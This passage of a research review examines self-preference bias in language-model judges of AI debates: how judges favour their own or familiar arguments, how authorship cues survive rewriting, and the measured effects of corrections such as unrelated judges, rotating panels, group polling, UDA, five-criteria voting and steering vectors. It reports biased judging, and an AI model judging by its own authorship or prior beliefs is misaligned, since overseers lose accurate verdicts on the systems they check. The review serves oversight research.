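Even a perfect rewriter would leave the judge's opinion in place, as the reading test by Mahbub and Feng suggests.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) studied this with questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Two copies of a model debated for three rounds, and a judge then chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers varied which model debated and which one judged. The share of ties depended mainly on the judge and little on the debaters. They concluded that judges keep their initial stance whoever is arguing.

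The share of ties is only an indirect measure of this. A judge could declare a tie in 20% of debates with every set of debaters and still choose different winners in the rest. The result shows that how often a judge picks a winner is stable, but only suggests that its choice of side is stable too. Radharapu and colleagues describe the result as compatible with self-preference, but it isn't evidence for it, because tie rates don't show whether a judge favours arguments by its own model.

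The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues tested how a judge's prior belief affects which side it chooses. They told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic before it judged a debate on a more specific claim. After the debate, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false belief. Both groups moved further towards what they already believed. Authorship could not have favoured either side, because the debaters were copies of one model.

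The debates did more to correct other judges. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the false beliefs, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the same debates, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Prior beliefs evidently influence some judges more than others, and rewriting the arguments would not change that.

The debaters' own beliefs can matter too. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended the position they believed. They asked each model every question five times and again in different words, kept only the questions on which all four models gave consistent answers, and had each pair of models argue both sides.

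Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, may have favoured debaters who argued for their beliefs simply because it agreed with them. Models often share moral views, and all four debaters, for example, put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. This may be a simpler explanation than models arguing better for what they believe. A second test suggests they don't, because when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, it rated those against as better, particularly in clarity and relevance.

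On either explanation, the advantage would remain after rewriting. It needn't favour one model over the other if both argue each side equally often. But if debaters choose their own sides, as they did in another part of the experiment, a model from the judge's family may more often pick the answer the judge already believes. That answer would then be a clue to authorship, and the judge's agreement with it would look like self-preference.

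### How a transcript can still reveal its author

A debate gives the judge more to go on than a single answer does. Suppose that each of a debater's three speeches contains a weak cue that makes the right author 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one. If the cues are independent, the odds after three speeches are

$$1.5^3 \approx 3.4$$

or about 77% in favour of the right author, compared with 60% after one speech. Real cues overlap, because a debater repeats its habits, so the gain would be smaller. A rewriter that seems to hide the author of a single speech may still fail over a whole debate, and researchers should test it on complete transcripts.

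Quotations are a particular difficulty because the rewriter leaves accurate ones alone, so their number and length can still help identify the author. Khan and colleagues found that Claude debaters used more quotations from the story than the other debaters did, but shorter ones, while GPT-4-Turbo's were mostly accurate.

Debaters also quote each other. In the invented dispute about the salty wells, B might quote A's claim that "the wells nearest the sea turned first". If the rewriter changes this sentence in A's speech but leaves the quotation in B's, the judge still sees A's original wording. B may also appear to have misquoted A, because the two versions no longer match. The rewriter should therefore replace each quotation of an opponent with the matching words from the rewritten speech. If it handles the two sides separately, a later step has to make these replacements.

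A model's typical lines of argument are harder to hide. One model may attack its opponent's evidence while another restates its own case, and some concede points more readily. Khan and colleagues reduced such differences by giving every debater the same plan: set out the case in the first round, criticise the opponent in the second, and answer criticism in the third. A shared plan makes the debaters more alike before any rewriting, without changing what they have said. Each debater still chooses its own evidence and objections, and a faithful rewriter has to keep them.

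## Would a different judge or another correction work better?

Rewriting the arguments doesn't change the judge. An experimenter could instead replace the judge, combine several judges, ask for the verdict differently, or alter the judge's internal state. If a capable judge unrelated to both debaters is available, using it is simpler than rewriting and can't damage an argument. The other methods have modest effects or serious side effects, and none of the experiments below used debates.

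### A judge from another family

A judge from a different model family than either debater has no text of its own to favour, but it may still prefer one side's style. It can also make the same errors as one of the debaters, since models from different developers share many weaknesses.

The main drawback of switching to an unrelated judge is that it may be less able. In the worked example with the debaters' sides assigned at random, the false side won 39% of debates when the judge was biased towards one debater. Suppose the only unrelated judge available notices half as much of the quality gap, so that $\delta$ is −0.25 instead of −0.5. The false side then wins 44% of debates, so the replacement makes more mistakes even though it doesn't favour either debater.

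A second judge can also serve as a check. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged all the answers, so any self-preference cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged a subsample of 50 queries to see how far the two judges agreed. A similar check on a sample of debates would show whether the choice of judge matters before anyone rewrites the arguments.

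### Several judges instead of one

A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. In the same example, the false side wins 38% of debates with an unbiased judge and 52% with a judge who has a bias of 0.6 towards it. If the biased judge joins two unbiased ones and all three vote independently, the false side wins 39% of debates, compared with 32% for three unbiased judges. But if all three share the bias, it wins 54%, slightly more than with one biased judge alone, because a majority vote strengthens whatever most of the panel leans towards.

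Having three judges score every question costs three times as much as using one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) has the judges take turns instead. The experimenter shuffles the questions and assigns them to the judges in a fixed rotation, so that each judge scores the same number. A judge's offset is the amount by which it scores above or below the panel's average. The offsets add up to zero by definition, so giving each judge an equal share of the questions cancels them out.

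With $n$ questions and $B$ judge calls per question, the variance of a model's average score, leaving aside the choice of questions, is

$$\frac{\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\gamma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}\ \text{(random judges)} \qquad \frac{\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}\ \text{(rotation)}$$

Here $\sigma_\beta^2$ is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variation between judges' offsets, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the remaining noise. For Gemini 3 Flash, the three values were 0, 0.435 and 0.661, so rotation cut the variance by 40%. Across five models, the reduction ranged from 27% to 40%.

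Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each arrangement disagreed with the full panel about which model came first. With the same number of judge calls, a single judge disagreed in 51.3% of repeated samples, randomly chosen judges in 32.8% and rotating judges in 20.0%.

These gains would probably be smaller in debate, because much of the variation between judges is in strictness, which affects both debaters equally and cancels out when a judge chooses between them. Rotating judges would make a ranking of debaters fairer when averaged over many debates, but the judge in any single debate would still decide with its full bias.

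The panel's average also depends on how well each judge scores. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own answers 8.02 out of 10, tied for its highest score, although the panel ranked them last. This looks like self-preference, but it may instead mean that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't tell the models apart, since it gave all five between 7.87 and 8.02.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Developers can also train judges to resemble one another. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used three small models from different families. For each of about 8,000 prompts, every model wrote up to five responses, and a program measured how close each response was in meaning to the other models' responses. The researchers then trained all three models, without human labels, to prefer the response closest to the group over the one furthest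 from it.

The researchers tested the judges on factual questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer 65.5% of the time before training and 50.6% after. Its accuracy on general judging tests rose from 63.2% to 66.7%. The whole process took 13.3 hours of GPU time, compared with 1.3 hours for the untrained judge.

However, the models wrote the test answers before the training, so the trained judge was no longer quite the model that wrote them. The result doesn't show whether it favours the answers it would write now, or separate self-preference from poor judging. When Liu and colleagues used three Qwen models as the group, the same judge's rate fell further, to 35.0%, even though models from one family presumably share more biases. The largest Qwen model got worse on one of the three question sets, from 21.4% to 31.1%.

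Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, leave the judges as they are and correct the ratings that come out of their verdicts. They start from Elo, the rating system used in chess, which updates a model's rating $R$ after each comparison:

$$R \leftarrow R + K(r-\hat p)$$

The result $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat p$ is the expected result, and $K$ sets how much one comparison counts. UDA replaces $K$ and $r$ with values from a small neural network, whose input includes how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt. The network can learn to give an answer less credit for a win if it resembles the judge's. It is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

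Ten models served as both candidates and judges. On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. On the researchers' own data, judges rated themselves between 21% below and 56% above the other judges' average before correction, and between 15% below and 4% above it afterward.

The plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. UDA is therefore mainly useful to someone who wants to run only one judge after the training, which took 450,000 comparisons.

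Zhang and colleagues also show why agreement among judges isn't enough. When they removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more, with a 66.2% reduction in spread, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than without any correction. The researchers acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

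Using UDA in debate would require the judge to write its own argument for comparison. UDA might then discount an argument for making the same points as the judge's, even when those points are right.

### Choosing on separate criteria

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes only the judge's instructions. The judge picks the better of two responses on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the response that wins most of them wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than five specific choices.

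To measure the effect, the researchers needed pairs of equally good responses. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every response out of ten in steps of 0.25, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They treated two responses to the same request as equally good if their averages differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their responses averaged 9.25 and 9.375.

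The judge then compares its own response with an equal one in both orders. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which it chooses its own both times. For the baseline $\rho_{\text{null}}$, the judge compares two equally good responses by other models, one of which the researchers have designated in advance, and they count how often it chooses that one both times. The bias is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

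Of the twenty judges, eight clearly favoured themselves and nine clearly favoured others. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs and the designated response in 43.4%, so its bias was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points.

Yang and colleagues believe that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for a style or length. It probably does so only partly, because a judge that scores lists higher may also write more of them than other models do. The remaining bias can then include a preference for the judge's own style.

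The pairs are also only roughly equal, since GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average. Claude's negative figure might mean that GPT-5 and Gemini rated Claude's responses higher than Claude did.

The researchers tried the five criteria on only four of the twenty judges, all with strong self-preference. Their self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so if the average is the mean of the four reductions, the other three reductions averaged about 19%. The judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better responses, and the only drawback was longer output.

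Picking the winner by a majority of five criteria may suit everyday requests better than debate. A false argument could win a debate on relevance, depth and clarity despite losing on accuracy and logic.

The measurements can also help in choosing a judge. DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B picked the clearly better response at least 82% of the time and had biases of less than five points in either direction.

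### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason step by step before it decides might make it check the arguments instead of relying on a first impression. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with their baseline for poor judging. The table shows the self-preference that remains after subtracting that baseline, in percentage points, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Competition maths | Multiple-choice exam | Programming |
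|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

With reasoning, uncorrected self-preference on the multiple-choice exam rose for four of the five judges, but corrected self-preference fell for all five. Roytburg and colleagues call the results inconsistent and say that self-preference rose on this exam, which is true only of the uncorrected figures for those four judges. Reasoning apparently made most of these judges more willing to accept wrong answers in general, but less partial to their own.

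In maths, two Qwen judges got much worse with reasoning. A judge that works through a problem again may repeat its original mistake and become more confident in it, which would strengthen the effect of shared belief. The comparison is rough, though, because the number of wrong answers differed between the two conditions. For Qwen2.5-14B in maths, there were 28 without reasoning and 122 with it.

Telling small models about their bias has done little to reduce their self-preference as judges. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, asking Qwen2.5-7B to reconsider its verdict for possible bias left its preference for its own wrong answers almost unchanged, at 64.6%, and lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 58.4%. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts raised the preference to 69.1%. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes similar warnings and second passes for newer judges, including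 Claude Opus 4.6, which may follow them better.

### Changing the judge's internal state

The most direct correction changes the model's activations while it judges. *Breaking the Mirror* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models decided which summary was better.

The researchers recorded the judge's internal state when it gave biased verdicts and when it gave unbiased ones. The average difference between the two is a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the judge's internal state to push it towards unbiased verdicts. They built a second kind of vector by searching for numbers that made the desired verdict more likely. They made each kind twice, once with labels showing the judge which summary was its own and once without. For comparison, they trained the judge on examples of good verdicts.

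| Method | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for the rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Average difference, unlabelled | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Search, labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Search, unlabelled | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A judge that always voted against itself would reverse every vote in the first two columns and none in the third. The average-difference vectors come close to this pattern, so they seem to push the judge away from its own summary whether or not that summary is better.

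Suppose that out of 100 verdicts, a judge votes for its own text 60 times, 40 of them justified and 20 not, and correctly votes for the rival 40 times. It starts with 80 correct verdicts. The best of the four steering vectors would lower that number to 61, while further training would raise it to 82. Training therefore looks more promising than steering, though it is unclear whether the researchers kept the test examples out of the training data.

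Both methods require access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges. The evidence also comes from one small judge on one task.

### Comparing the methods and combining them with rewriting

The percentages in the next table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 97% for steering is the share of selected bad votes that changed, and a coin toss would change about 50%. The 31.5% for separate criteria is the drop in excess votes on equal pairs, and the 27% to 40% for rotation is the drop in the variance of scores. The last column is partly inference, because few of these experiments measured recognition or familiarity.

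| Method | Access needed | Effect on bias | Effect on correct verdicts | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rewriting | The texts and a rewriter | 30% to 61% lower in four judges | Not measured | Recognition and familiarity |
| Unrelated judge | Another capable model | No own text to favour | Depends on the new judge | Recognition and part of familiarity; the new judge has beliefs of its own |
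| Rotating judges | Several models, no extra calls | Score variance 27% to 40% lower than with random judges | Single verdicts unchanged | Averages out all three, except what the judges share |
| Group polling | Weights of several models | Own wrong answer chosen 50.6% of the time, down from 65.5% | Accuracy up 3.5 points | Familiarity and shared belief |
| UDA | Many verdicts from several judges | Highest self-overrating down from 56% to 4% | Ratings closer to people's | Any likeness to the judge's own answer |
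| Five criteria | Instructions only | 31.5% lower in four judges | Clear cases about the same | Perhaps recognition and familiarity |
| Reasoning first | Instructions only | Lower in 11 of 15 tests, higher in 4 | Not reported | Unclear; may strengthen shared belief |
| Steering | Model weights | Up to 97% of unjustified self-votes reversed | Many reversed | Unclear; pushes votes away from the judge's own text |

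Rewriting combines most naturally with a change of judges. Rewriting evens out the style but leaves the judges' beliefs alone, and judges with different opinions can offset one another's beliefs. All the judges can read the same rewritten transcript, so adding judges doesn't require more rewriting. Separate criteria and reasoning are also easy to add because they only change the instructions, but reasoning needs testing on the particular judge first.

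Group polling happens before any judging, so it doesn't interfere with rewriting either. UDA is less compatible with rewriting, because the rewriter would have to restate the judge's own answer before the network could compare it with the others. A steering vector made from original texts might not work on rewritten ones, and a new vector could still reverse correct verdicts.

As a control, an unrelated judge can read both the original and the rewritten debates, which can also show whether rewriting is worth the extra work. If it gives the same verdicts on both versions, using that judge alone would take less work.
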